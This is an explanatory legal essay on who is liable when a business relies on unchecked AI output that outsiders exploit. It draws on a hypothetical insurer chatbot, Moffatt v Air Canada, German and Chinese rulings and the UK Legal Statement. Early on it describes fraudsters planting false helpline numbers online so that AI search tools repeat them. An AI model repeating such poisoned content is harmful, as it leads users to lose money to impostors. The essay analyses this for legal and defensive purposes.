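# Who is liable when an institution relies on unverified AI output that others exploit

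## The parties, the pattern and the legal terms

Organisations now pass AI output to customers, use it in their own decisions and build it into software, often before anyone has checked it against an independent source. Sometimes the output is wrong, an outsider exploits the error, and someone else loses money or is harmed. Courts must then decide who is liable. Very few have yet decided a case involving all these parties, and most of the law comes by analogy from older rules about careless statements, contractors, fraud and defective products.

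In a hypothetical case, a policyholder asks the assistant on an insurer's website how to report a claim. The insurer bought the assistant from a software company. The assistant replies with a "claims hotline" number that a fraudster planted online for AI systems to pick up. The insurer keeps a directory of its own telephone numbers but never compared the assistant's answers with it. The policyholder calls the number, follows the instructions of someone who seems to work for the insurer, and loses $100,000. The fraudster disappears.

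The insurer is the *institution*, the organisation that uses an AI system and acts on its output or passes it on (statutes often call it the deployer). The software company is the *vendor*. The fraudster is the *exploiter*, a person who knowingly takes advantage of an error in AI output. Any business whose website or search engine carried the planted number is an *intermediary*. The insurer skipped *verification*, which means checking the output against an independent source before passing it on. The number counts as a *hallucination* in the broad sense of false output that an AI system presents as fact. Comparing it with the directory would have caught the error whether the assistant invented the number or copied it from a poisoned web page.

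The pattern has three forms:

- The exploiter plants an error, as in the hotline case, or waits for one to appear.
- A customer or trading partner holds the institution to a mistaken offer that its AI system made.
- An attacker uses a flaw that unchecked AI work let through, such as a security hole in AI-written code.

The planted hotline closely resembles real scams. *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (Globes, 2026) reports that three Israeli security researchers found active campaigns against 374 brands, including the banks Chase, Citi and Wells Fargo. The fraudsters post false helpline numbers on government sites, university sites and social media, where AI search tools and chatbots find them and repeat them as fact. The tools continue to draw on archived copies after a site removes the post. The figure of 374 is the number of brands targeted and does not show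 how often callers lost anything.

Couch-Friedman (2026) reports in *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results* that Marcia Hannon nearly lost $4,500. Hannon searched Google for a way to contact Swiss International Air Lines, called the number it displayed and signed a card authorisation that carried the airline's logo. A merchant with no link to the airline then tried to charge her the money, but American Express had already flagged the charge as suspicious and declined it.

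Both accounts concern general search tools. In the hotline case, the false number appears on the insurer's own website, so the policyholder has more reason to trust it and an obvious party to sue.

The second form involves different parties. *Courts to Companies* (2026), from the payments news outlet PYMNTS, reported that courts, regulators and insurers were leaving businesses to pay for policies that their chatbots had made up. Many customers who rely on such an answer are honest. When a customer notices the mistake and takes advantage of it, the customer is the exploiter and the institution stands to lose.

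### What a negligence claim has to show

Negligence is the civil wrong of causing harm through carelessness. It doesn't require a contract between the parties, so the policyholder can try to sue the insurer, the vendor and any intermediary for it. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* explains that English courts require a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and a foreseeable loss caused by the breach. American courts require much the same elements. In English courts, the claimant must prove the case on the balance of probabilities, meaning it is more likely true than not.

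A *duty of care* is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm a particular person or class of people. A defendant is not liable for carelessness towards somebody to whom it owes no such duty. The insurer's liability therefore depends on whether it owed its policyholder a duty to take care that a telephone number was accurate. It is harder to say whether the vendor owed a duty, because it never dealt with the policyholder. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, examined this kind of supply chain in *AI and the Law* (2025). One company may gather the training data, another build the general-purpose model, a third adapt it and a fourth write the software around it. The Law Commission found it unclear at present which of them owe the eventual victim a duty. "Vendor" can therefore mean several businesses, some of which the insurer may never have heard of.

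*Breach* means taking less care than a reasonable person or organisation would. A wrong answer from the assistant does not prove breach, because breach depends on what the insurer did beforehand. Suppose the insurer had compared every number with its directory each night, and the fraudster's number went undetected for an hour one afternoon. The policyholder would have lost the same $100,000, even though the insurer might well have taken reasonable care.

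The Law Commission imagines a household robot that injures an infant even though its makers tested it rigorously. Some risk of injury is foreseeable when a robot moves around near a small child. But makers who took every reasonable precaution are not in breach, so the family has no claim in negligence.

*Factual causation* (the "but for" test) requires that the loss would not have happened without the breach. If the insurer had checked the number, the assistant would presumably have given the real one and the policyholder would have reached the real claims desk. The test would not be met if the policyholder had already found the fraudster's number through a search engine and was about to ring it.

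AI systems pose a particular difficulty here because even their developers often cannot explain why a system produced a given output. The Law Commission warns that a victim may need costly expert evidence, and that the technical details may be trade secrets. In the hotline case, the policyholder can pursue the insurer without examining the model, by showing only that a comparison with the directory would have exposed the number. A claim that the vendor designed the assistant badly probably does require examining how it works internally.

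*Legal causation*, which American lawyers call proximate cause, limits liability to harm that was a reasonably foreseeable result of the breach. The defendant need not have foreseen exactly how the harm came about. To show that the harm was unforeseeable, an insurer would have to persuade a court that fraud through a false telephone number was not among the risks of leaving telephone numbers unchecked. Its more promising argument is that the fraudster's deliberate crime was an *intervening act*, a later act by someone else that may end an earlier wrongdoer's responsibility.

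The last element is *damage*. A negligence claim requires a loss, so Hannon would have had little to sue for once American Express had stopped the charge. The policyholder has clearly suffered a loss, but it is *pure economic loss*, meaning financial loss that does not result from injury to a person or damage to property. Courts are more reluctant to find a duty of care for such losses.

### Contract, tort and liability without fault

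Negligence is a *tort*, a civil wrong for which people are liable whether or not they agreed to anything. *Contract* duties come from agreement. In the hotline case, the insurer has two contracts, the insurance policy with the policyholder and the supply agreement with the vendor. The policyholder and the vendor have no contract with each other.

In the supply agreement, the insurer and the vendor can set a standard of accuracy, cap what the vendor pays if the assistant fails, or have the vendor promise to cover the insurer's losses. These terms divide losses between the two companies, but they do not ordinarily take away the claim of a policyholder who never agreed to them.

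Tort law can make one party liable to another even when they have no contract. The classic case, which the Law Commission also uses, is *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), a Scottish appeal about a snail in a bottle of ginger beer. The House of Lords allowed the woman who drank from the bottle to sue the producer, although she had no contract with him. A policyholder suing the vendor would be in a similar position, except that the ginger beer caused illness, while the false hotline caused only financial loss.

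Contract and tort claims also measure loss differently. Contract damages aim to put the claimant in the position he or she would have been in if the promise had been performed, and tort damages aim to put the claimant in the position he or she would have been in without the wrong. The two amounts are about the same for the hotline, but they differ when a customer holds an institution to a mistaken offer. If the insurer's assistant wrongly promises a $5,000 rebate and a court treats the promise as binding, the customer gets $5,000. In tort the customer gets only what he or she lost by believing the promise, which may be nothing.

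The law also distinguishes *fault liability* from *strict liability*. Negligence is a form of fault liability because the claimant must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the defendant is liable however careful it was, provided the claimant proves the facts the rule requires. Contract liability can be of either kind. A business that guarantees a result is in breach if it doesn't deliver that result, while one that promises only reasonable care is in breach only if it fails to take that care.

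The best-known strict liability rules concern defective products. In the United Kingdom, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for death, personal injury and damage to private property, as A&O Shearman note. These categories do not include money handed to a fraudster. The choice between fault and strict liability matters most when everyone behaved reasonably but harm still occurred, because under a fault rule the victim then bears the loss.

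### Why the AI system itself cannot be liable

A *legal person* can hold rights, owe duties and appear in court as a party. Humans and companies are legal persons, but an AI system is not, so nobody can sue or prosecute it. Responsibility therefore has to rest with the people and companies that develop, deploy and use the system. Freshfields start from this point in *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026).

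*Vicarious liability* makes one legal person answer for a wrong that another committed, typically an employer for an employee. If a human call handler had carelessly read out the fraudster's number, the insurer would have been liable for the handler's negligence, even if its managers had hired and trained the handler well. But the insurer cannot be vicariously liable for the assistant, because the assistant is not a legal person and so owes no duty and can commit no tort. The barrister Anirudh Mandagere (2026) makes the same point in *You could be liable for not using AI*, arguing that vicarious liability needs a tort by another person.

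That does not relieve the insurer of liability. The policyholder has to show that a person or company was careless, for example in choosing this assistant, connecting it to the open web or letting its answers go out unchecked. If an employee did one of these things carelessly in the course of the job, vicarious liability applies in the ordinary way, as Tom Whittaker explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*. The barrister Matthew Lavy told the Law Gazette that in most real examples the cause of harm is somebody's decision to use AI, or not to use it.

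In some cases there may still be no one to sue. The Law Commission calls these "liability gaps" and thinks they are most likely with highly autonomous systems, whose behaviour is hardest to predict and control. It ended its paper by raising a "potentially radical" option, giving AI systems some form of legal personality, but it made no proposal and doubted that the systems of 2025 were advanced enough. Legal personality would do little for the policyholder unless the law also required the system to hold assets or carry insurance, because otherwise it would have no money to pay a claim. The Law Commission also notes that a gap is not necessarily a defect, since much of the harm that people and companies cause already goes uncompensated.

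### The UK Legal Statement of July 2026

The Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms, which the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published on 7 July 2026, is the fullest attempt so far to apply these rules to AI under English law. The taskforce is an industry-led group, supported by the Ministry of Justice, that promotes the use of English law for new technology. Its chair, Sir Geoffrey Vos, is Master of the Rolls, the most senior civil judge in England and Wales.

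Lavy led the six barristers who drafted the Statement. The others were Richard Munden, Lucy McCormick, Iain Munro, Isabel Barter and Jacob Turner. 5RB, Munden's chambers, reports in *‘Liability for AI Harms’ Legal Statement published* that the team consulted eight academics and practitioners, and that a public consultation on a first draft ran in January and February 2026. Whittaker was one of the eight, so he was summarising a document he had been consulted on.

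Vos (2026), in the *John Lehane Memorial Lecture*, said the drafters set out to answer when developers and others in the supply chain are liable for harm, when the professionals, businesses and individuals who use AI are liable, and when a professional is liable for failing to use it. Lavy told the Law Gazette that the team deliberately gave no opinion on what the law should be.

The Statement does not bind any court. Its drafters say that it is not legal advice and that nobody should rely on it for "any particular circumstances", as quoted by Mills & Reeve in *FutureProof* (2026). It may still carry weight, because English courts have cited and followed the taskforce's earlier conclusions on cryptocurrency, according to Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). Lawyers at Pinsent Masons, in *AI developer liability for harms linked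 to autonomy of their systems*, expect this one to be highly influential too. Both firms have an interest in the subject (Turner practises at Fountain Court), but the record on cryptocurrency is a fair reason to take the document seriously. It remains a prediction, however, and its drafters observed that no English court appeared to have applied negligence to an AI failure.

The UKJT Legal Statement covers only the private law of England and Wales, and only people who did not set out to cause harm, so it bears on the insurer and the vendor far more than on the fraudster. It does not cover how contracts form through AI systems, which is often the main issue when a customer holds an institution to a mistaken offer. It also excludes public authorities' use of AI, as Stevens & Bolton note in *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). If a government benefits office, rather than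 an insurer, had given out the false hotline, the Statement would offer no direct guidance.

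## Whether the institution owes the victim a duty

The policyholder who lost $100,000 through the false hotline faces two difficulties in showing that the insurer owed a duty of care. A fraudster took the money, and courts seldom make one person pay for another's crime. The loss is purely financial, which also makes a duty harder to establish. The law makes exceptions on both points, and the rule on careless statements is the most promising for the policyholder.

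### Causing harm and failing to prevent it

The common law requires people to take care not to injure others, but it rarely requires them to protect others from third parties. A driver must try not to hit a pedestrian, but a passer-by who sees a pickpocket at work need not shout a warning. Lawyers often call this the difference between acts and omissions. The labels can mislead, because a driver who forgets to brake is plainly liable even though forgetting to brake is an omission. The UK Supreme Court now prefers to ask whether the defendant made matters worse for the claimant or merely failed to make them better.

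*Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023) is a harsh example. Fraudsters tricked Fiona Philipp into sending £700,000 to accounts abroad. The Supreme Court held that the bank's duty of care did not require it to question payments she had clearly authorised. Barclays had only carried out her instructions and had not given her any false information.

Lawyers could say either that the insurer in the hotline case gave its customer a criminal's telephone number or that it failed to protect its customer from a criminal. The first description is more accurate. Without the assistant, the policyholder would probably have found the real number on the policy document, so the false answer made matters worse. If the policyholder had instead found the criminal's number on social media, and the insurer had known of the scam but published no warning, the insurer would have failed to help, and the policyholder would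 need one of the exceptions.

### When there is a duty to guard against a wrongdoer

A person who creates a *source of danger* may have to take care that others do not set it off. In *Haynes v Harwood* (1935), a driver left a horse-drawn van unattended in a busy street. A boy threw a stone, the horses bolted, and a policeman was hurt stopping them. The Court of Appeal held the van's owners liable.

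The UK Legal Statement considers whether an AI system could be a danger of this kind. According to A&O Shearman, it says it is "not impossible" that a developer could be liable for releasing a system without suitable safeguards despite knowing what harm misuse could do. The Statement says such cases are likely to be rare, especially for general-purpose systems, and compares the developer to a knife manufacturer who knows that some knives will be used in violent crimes. A&O Shearman doubt the comparison because misuse of an AI model could do far more widespread harm. They also cite *Begum v Maran* (2021), in which the Court of Appeal thought it arguable that a shipbroker had created a source of danger by selling a ship for scrap. The broker knew that the ship would probably go to Bangladesh, where shipbreaking was dangerous work.

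The knife comparison fits the insurer badly because the insurer runs one assistant, under its own name, for a narrow purpose, rather than selling a general tool to strangers. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) reports the drafters' general view that businesses deploying AI are unlikely to be liable for a bad actor's misuse unless the system was obviously dangerous or they failed to use a power to prevent the misuse when they should have. The insurer had such a power, since it could have checked the assistant's answers against its own directory.

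A defendant may also *assume responsibility* for protecting someone. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a customer's house went out for wallpaper and left the front door unlocked, although the customer had asked him to secure it. A thief walked in and stole jewellery. The decorator had to pay for it because he had undertaken to guard against thieves.

An institution may also owe a duty because it has control over the wrongdoer. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), young offenders escaped from an island camp while their supervisors slept, and damaged a yacht. The House of Lords held that the Home Office could owe the yacht's owners a duty, because the offenders were in its custody. The insurer has no such control over a fraudster it has never met.

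American courts reach similar results through *special relationships*. The Restatement of Torts, a summary of American case law that many judges follow, lists relationships that oblige one party to protect the other, including innkeeper and guest, school and student, and landlord and tenant. A relationship with the wrongdoer can also create a duty. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's highest court held that psychotherapists must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim of a dangerous patient. The list does not include insurer and policyholder. Courts can add to it, but it is part of the rules on physical harm, so it is of little help to someone who has lost only money.

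### Why purely financial loss is harder to recover

*Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973) shows how English law limits liability for lost profit caused by carelessness. Contractors digging up a road cut the power cable to a factory, and metal in the furnace began to solidify. The Court of Appeal awarded the factory £368 for the damaged metal and £400 for the lost profit on it. It awarded nothing for the £1,767 that the factory would have earned from four more batches while the power was off, although the same careless act had caused that loss.

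Judges worry mainly about the number of possible claims. A severed cable causes limited physical damage, but it may disrupt business for everyone in the district and then for their customers. The American judge Benjamin Cardozo warned in *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931) of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Courts also assume that businesses can divide financial risks among themselves by contract.

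These reasons apply only weakly to the hotline. The people at risk are those who ask the insurer's assistant how to make a claim, and the insurer knows who its policyholders are. The size of the loss is harder to predict, since one caller might lose $500 and another their life savings.

### Negligent misstatement

The main exception for financial loss concerns careless statements. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), an advertising agency wanted to know whether a client could pay its bills. The client's bank gave a favourable reference but said it did so "without responsibility". The client then collapsed, and the agency lost about £17,000. The House of Lords held that a person who assumes responsibility for information they give can owe a duty to someone who relies on it, even without a contract between them. The agency's claim still failed, because the bank had expressly declined that responsibility.

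The tort that grew from this case has five elements, which the Supreme Court of Canada set out in *Queen v. Cognos* (1993):

1. The defendant owed the claimant a duty of care.
2. The defendant's statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
3. The defendant made it negligently.
4. The claimant reasonably relied on it.
5. The reliance caused the claimant loss.

English courts likewise find a duty most readily when the speaker knows who will rely on the statement and for what purpose. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), an investor relied on a company's audited accounts when deciding to take it over. The House of Lords held that the auditors owed the investor no duty, because they had not prepared the accounts to guide people buying shares.

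In the United States, many courts follow section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts. It covers people who supply false information in the course of their business, or in another transaction in which they have a financial interest. They are liable to those who justifiably rely on the information if they failed to take reasonable care in obtaining or communicating it. Only the limited group of people whom the supplier meant to guide, or knew the recipient meant to guide, can sue. The loss must also come from the kind of transaction the supplier had in mind. Section 552 refers to guidance for others "in their business transactions", so the insurer might argue that it does not protect a consumer reporting a claim.

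### Moffatt v Air Canada

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, is the best-known ruling on a chatbot's misstatement. On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in that answer linked to a page where the airline said it did not accept applications after travel.

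Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto that day and a ticket home on 16 November, applied for the refund the next day, and exchanged emails with the airline for months. An Air Canada representative admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline would update it, but Air Canada refused to pay.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot". The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether on a fixed page or in a chatbot's answer. The argument would have been weak even if a human representative had given the information, because a company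 can communicate only through people or tools that it chooses.

Air Canada also pointed out that the right answer was one click away. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should trust its "Bereavement travel" page more than its chatbot, or why they should check one part of its website against another. Moffatt had no reason to know which part was accurate, so relying on the chatbot was reasonable.

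However, a defendant may owe no duty to a claimant who should have checked a statement before relying on it. In *NRAM v Steel* (2018), a lender gave up its security for a loan because the borrower's solicitor had wrongly written that the borrower was paying off the whole debt. The UK Supreme Court held that the solicitor owed the lender no duty, because a reasonable lender would have checked its own file first. Neither a grieving passenger nor a policyholder who asks an insurer for its telephone number has such a file to check.

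Rivers awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, the difference between what he paid for the flights and the bereavement fare. With C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees, the total came to C$812.02. The damages look C$10 too low, because the two ticket prices in the decision add up to C$1,640.36, but Rivers used C$1,630.36.

The ruling carries little formal weight. The tribunal is an online body for claims of up to C$5,000, as Alexander Holburn's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal* explains. Moffatt had no lawyer. Air Canada, represented by an employee, relied on its contract terms without producing them and gave no information about what kind of chatbot it had used. McMillan's *A Word of Caution* notes that the chatbot may not have used AI. Rivers took a single sentence to find a duty of care, based on the commercial relationship between a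 service provider and a consumer. *Proving AI's misrepresentation*, in the Canadian Bar Association's magazine CBA National, concluded that small claims courts would probably not set the rules on AI and corporate liability.

### Later rulings on chatbots

No similar American case appeared to have been decided by June 2026, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026), in *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*, found no reported South African case either, though they thought courts there might well adopt Moffatt's reasoning.

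The closest later decision comes from the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany, which ruled against the cosmetic treatment company Aesthetify on 12 May 2026. When asked whether the company's two managing directors, both doctors, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, its chatbot said they were. In other answers it gave them specialist titles that do not exist. In its judgment, published by the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the court treated these answers as the company's own misleading commercial conduct.

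Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that nobody could have foreseen its answers. It relied on a rule of German competition law under which a business that gives others the opportunity to break the law, such as an online marketplace, need only take reasonable steps to prevent breaches. The court held that this rule did not apply, because the chatbot was not a third party and the company had broken the law itself. The court took it as proof of the company's control that Aesthetify quickly stopped the false answers after the complaint with a new instruction and a keyword filter. The company would have lost even under the more lenient rule, because patients were obviously going to ask about qualifications and it could have added the filter before launch.

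Aesthetify's claim that it had trained the chatbot only on accurate material was no defence, as the lawyer Marian Klingebiel points out in *Liability for AI* (2026). The court also rejected the argument that consumers know they must fact-check a chatbot. It thought that many people trust a computer's answer more than a human's, and that Aesthetify would hardly have installed the chatbot if its customers distrusted it. The court left open whether a business is also liable for errors that a user provokes with leading questions, which matters when the user is the one exploiting the errors.

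The Hamm ruling supports Moffatt in treating a chatbot's answers as the company's own statements, but it does not establish a duty of care. The claim was for an injunction under unfair competition law, and the only money at stake was €260 in warning costs. The court gave permission to appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, and the ruling was not yet final in June 2026. ASIS International's *Court Holds Google Liable for Incorrect AI Answers* (2026) reports that a Munich court has held Google responsible for false statements in its AI search summaries.

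By contrast, a Chinese court ruled for an AI developer. In June 2025 a user asked the developer's app about a university, and it invented a campus. When the user produced evidence that the campus did not exist, the app offered compensation and suggested a lawsuit in the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user then sued the developer for nearly 10,000 yuan. According to the news outlet Sixth Tone, the court dismissed the claim because an AI system is not a legal person and cannot make binding promises, and because the developer had not authorised it to speak for the company. The lawyers Song and Wang add that the developer had met its duty of care by using common industry measures to improve accuracy and by warning users about errors. Neither side appealed.

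The Hangzhou ruling is compatible with Moffatt because the facts differed. The Hangzhou developer offered a general-purpose app, which gave a false answer about a university the developer didn't run, whereas Air Canada's chatbot answered questions about the airline on the airline's own website. If the university had put the same assistant on its admissions page, its position would have been much closer to Air Canada's.

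### When a chatbot's words count as the business's own

The UK Legal Statement draws a similar distinction. In English law, liability for a negligent misstatement falls on whoever made the statement, had it made on their behalf or adopted it. Enyo Law note that there is no English authority on whether an AI system can make a statement on someone's behalf. The drafters therefore reasoned from general principles.

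They concluded that a business may be liable if it presents a chatbot as communicating for it, or if it states or implies that the chatbot's answers are true. Slaughter and May explain that a business may imply, by putting a chatbot on its website, that it has authorised what appears there, and a court would then probably treat the answers as the business's own. American agency law has a comparable doctrine called *apparent authority*, which depends on what the business led customers to believe the chatbot could do, not on what the business had actually allowed. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* applies this doctrine to customer service chatbots.

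The drafters thought, however, that someone who merely passes on text labelled as AI output, with no knowledge or belief about whether it is true, is probably not responsible for its accuracy. A&O Shearman add that the business may still have made implied statements about how it developed or tested the tool. Shoosmiths' *New tech old law part 2* therefore advises organisations to tell users that they are dealing with AI, that its answers may be wrong, and that those answers do not represent the organisation's views.

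A notice that answers "may contain errors" is unlikely to protect every business that uses one. Such a notice is hard to reconcile with an insurer's invitation to call "our claims hotline", because customers have no better source for the insurer's number than the insurer. English law also limits disclaimers. In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1989), a surveyor carelessly valued a house for a mortgage lender, and the buyer relied on the valuation. The House of Lords held that the surveyor's disclaimer was unreasonable and therefore had no effect against an ordinary home buyer. Consumer legislation now applies a fairness test to such notices.

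### The insurer's duty in the hotline case

The false number appeared on the insurer's website, in answer to a question about its claims process. Under the tests in Moffatt and the Legal Statement, a court would probably treat it as the insurer's statement. The insurer knew what policyholders would do with the number and had no reason to expect them to check it elsewhere. This comes close to the assumption of responsibility that *Hedley Byrne* requires.

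The insurer's best reply is that its duty did not extend to this kind of loss. Moffatt lost money by paying a fare to Air Canada, with no criminal involved, whereas here a thief took the money and the insurer gained nothing. In *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton* (2021), the UK Supreme Court held that the purpose of advice determines which losses the adviser must take care to prevent. The insurer would say that it gave the number to help people report claims, not to protect their savings from thieves.

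The policyholder has the stronger argument on this point. People ask an insurer for its phone number to be sure of reaching the insurer, and impostors are an obvious reason to want that assurance. The barrister Jasper Wong argues that *Manchester Building Society* and its companion case, *Khan v Meadows* (2021), suggest that businesses do owe customers a duty over a chatbot's misstatements. He accepts that the question awaits an authoritative ruling, and no English court has yet decided it, with or without a fraudster involved.

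In England the policyholder might avoid the question of duty by suing for breach of contract. Under section 50 of the Consumer Rights Act 2015, information that a trader gives a consumer about itself or its service can become a term of their contract if the consumer takes it into account when making a decision about the service. A claims number that the policyholder used because the insurer supplied it arguably qualifies.

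The claim would be much weaker for someone outside the expected audience. Suppose the policyholder posted the number on a forum and a stranger insured elsewhere called it. The insurer had no dealings with the stranger and did not supply the number for that purpose, so a duty would be hard to establish under either *Caparo* or section 552.

### Public bodies

The answer may change if a government benefits office gives out the false number. In the United States, the Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the federal government for its employees' negligence, but it excludes claims that arise out of misrepresentation. In *United States v. Neustadt* (1961), the Supreme Court applied this exclusion to a careless government appraisal that led buyers to overpay for a house. The exclusion would probably also defeat a claim that a federal agency gave out a false hotline number. The Act also excludes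 claims based on discretionary policy decisions, which might include the decision to use an AI assistant at all. State immunity laws vary widely.

English public bodies owe a duty of care in negligence where a private person would, so they usually need not protect people from dangers they did not create. In *Tindall v Chief Constable of Thames Valley* (2024), police attending an accident on an icy road put up a warning sign, then removed it and left while the ice was still there. Another car later skidded on the ice and hit Malcolm Tindall's, killing both drivers. The Supreme Court held that the police owed Tindall no duty because they had left the road no more dangerous than they found it.

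Tindall's widow also argued that the police had made matters worse by displacing Martin Kendall, the driver in the first accident, who had been warning other motorists before the police arrived. The court accepted that a person who stops someone else from helping can owe a duty to the person who needed the help. But the defendant must have known, or had reason to know, that they were preventing help, and nothing showed that the officers had reason to know Kendall had been warning motorists.

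A benefits office that gives out a fraudster's number has made matters worse, although the victim must still show that the office assumed responsibility for the information. An office that only hears of the scam and publishes no warning is in much the same position as the police in *Tindall*. But it might owe a duty if it persuaded a charity to take down a warning by promising to publish its own, and then never did.

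## How much checking reasonable care requires

Even if the insurer owed its policyholder a duty of care over the hotline number, it is liable in negligence only if it took less care than a reasonable insurer would have. An assistant may answer thousands of questions a day, and no court would expect staff to research every reply. The difficulty is deciding which checks a reasonable insurer would have paid for.

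### The Hand formula

The best-known test comes from an American shipping case, *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge loaded with flour broke loose in New York harbour and drifted against a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in it. The barge sank. Its attendant could have called for help in time, but he had been ashore for 21 hours. To decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board, Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of the precaution (B) with the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Leaving out a precaution is negligent when:

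B < P × L

Hand concluded that a reasonable owner would have had an attendant aboard during the working day. A precaution often removes only part of a risk, so only the loss it would prevent is weighed against its burden. JOLT Digest, published at Harvard Law School, applies Hand's formula to human oversight of AI.

Suppose one in every 50,000 of the assistant's answers leads to a $100,000 fraud. The expected loss is then $2 an answer. Software that compares each answer with the insurer's own directory costs $0.50 an answer and removes 90% of the risk, or $1.80 of expected loss. Reasonable care requires the software because it costs less than the loss it prevents.

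The software leaves an expected loss of $0.20 per answer, perhaps because some answers give a fraudulent web link instead of a telephone number. Reasonable care does not require an employee to read every answer, because that would cost $4 per answer and save at most $0.20. The result may change if the employee reads only the answers that tell customers whom to contact or pay. If these make up one answer in 50 and carry all the remaining risk, the review costs an average of $0.08 across all answers and is worth doing if it catches more than 40% of the errors the software missed.

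| Precaution | Average cost per answer | Expected loss prevented | Required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic comparison with the directory | $0.50 | $1.80 | Yes |
| Human review of every answer after the comparison | $4.00 | $0.20 at most | No |
| Human review of one answer in 50 after the comparison | $0.08 | $0.20 at most | Only if it catches more than 40% of the remaining errors |

English judges weigh the same considerations without using a formula. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball flew out of a ground and hit a woman standing in the road. Batsmen had hit a ball that far only about six times in 30 years, and the House of Lords held that the club was not negligent in failing to do more to prevent it.

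### What the formula leaves out

The formula requires a probability that the insurer is unlikely to know. If the insurer tested 10,000 answers and found no false numbers, it could be 95% confident only that the true rate was below about three in 10,000. If every false number led to a $100,000 fraud, the expected loss could be as high as $30 an answer, 15 times the figure in the example. Automatic comparison would then be even more clearly worthwhile, and the $3 of expected loss it left would still be less than the $4 cost of reading each answer.

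The probability also depends on the exploiter, because fraudsters look for companies that don't check, whereas a storm is no more likely to strike an unattended barge. An insurer that has had no trouble so far may therefore be underestimating its risk. When a fraudster succeeds, the losses come close together, because the assistant may give the same planted number to everyone who asks until somebody notices.

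The insurer pays for the check, while its policyholders bear most of the losses from fraud. The formula gives a dollar the same weight whether the insurer spends it or a policyholder loses it, even when the policyholder's dollars are life savings. It also leaves out what the insurer promised. If the insurer had guaranteed its customers that an employee would confirm every contact number, skipping that check could breach the contract, even if the check cost more than it saved.

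Judges and juries rarely have figures this precise and seldom do the calculation. They usually make a broader judgment about what was sensible. *When AI Gets It Wrong* (Cybersecurity Law & Strategy, 2026) predicts that when a business relies on AI output, American courts will consider how important the decision was, whether the business could have verified the output, and how foreseeable an error was. The insurer does badly on all three, because its customers were about to discuss money, it had a directory to check against, and the risk of hallucination was well known.

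### Custom, professional standards and internal policies

Defendants often cite industry custom, which American courts treat as useful but not conclusive evidence of reasonable care. Custom is useful because it shows which precautions are practical. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios missed storm warnings and lost their coal barges in a gale. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting useful equipment. The insurer could likewise be held liable even if no other insurer checked its assistant's answers against a directory.

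English courts give more weight to the customs of a profession. Under *Bolam v Friern Hospital* (1957), a professional is not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of professional opinion accepts as proper. *Bolitho v City & Hackney* (1998) added that the opinion must withstand logical analysis, as Legal Futures' *The evolving standard* explains. Lawyers who cite unchecked AI research therefore could not rely on *Bolam* merely because many colleagues do the same, and would need a sensible reason for not looking up the cases.

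The UK Legal Statement applies these tests to AI. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) reports the Statement's view that reasonable care will be "profession-specific, task-specific, and situation-specific", and that courts will need expert evidence on what a competent professional would have done. A doctor who does not understand a diagnostic tool will find it hard to show that they used it carefully. According to Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI*, the drafters think courts will probably find professionals negligent if they do not supervise an AI system's work. The drafters also expect professionals to investigate and test a system before using it.

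The barristers James Hall and Mark Erridge argue in Gatehouse Chambers' *AI Hallucinations and Professional Liability* (2026) that a professional who relies on unverified output will probably escape liability only if the output cannot be independently verified and it is reasonable to trust the system. They know of no legal AI system whose work a human could not verify. This exception would not help the insurer either, because its own directory contained the right number.

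An insurer's help desk is not a profession in the *Bolam* sense, so a court would ask what a reasonable insurer would have done. Mandagere notes that the Legal Statement describes industry guidance and expert evidence as a "useful yardstick" for breach. The United States has no single federal standard for the careful use of AI. In *Negligence & AI*, Och expects American courts to build one from industry practice, voluntary frameworks, expert testimony and companies' own policies.

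A company's own policy can be damaging evidence against it. If the insurer's AI policy said that staff would verify all contact details, and nobody did, the policyholder could use it to show that the insurer knew of the risk and thought the check affordable. The policy is therefore evidence about both P and B in the formula. It is not conclusive, because a company may set itself a higher standard than the law requires. Och advises companies to adopt realistic policies and follow them, rather than have none.

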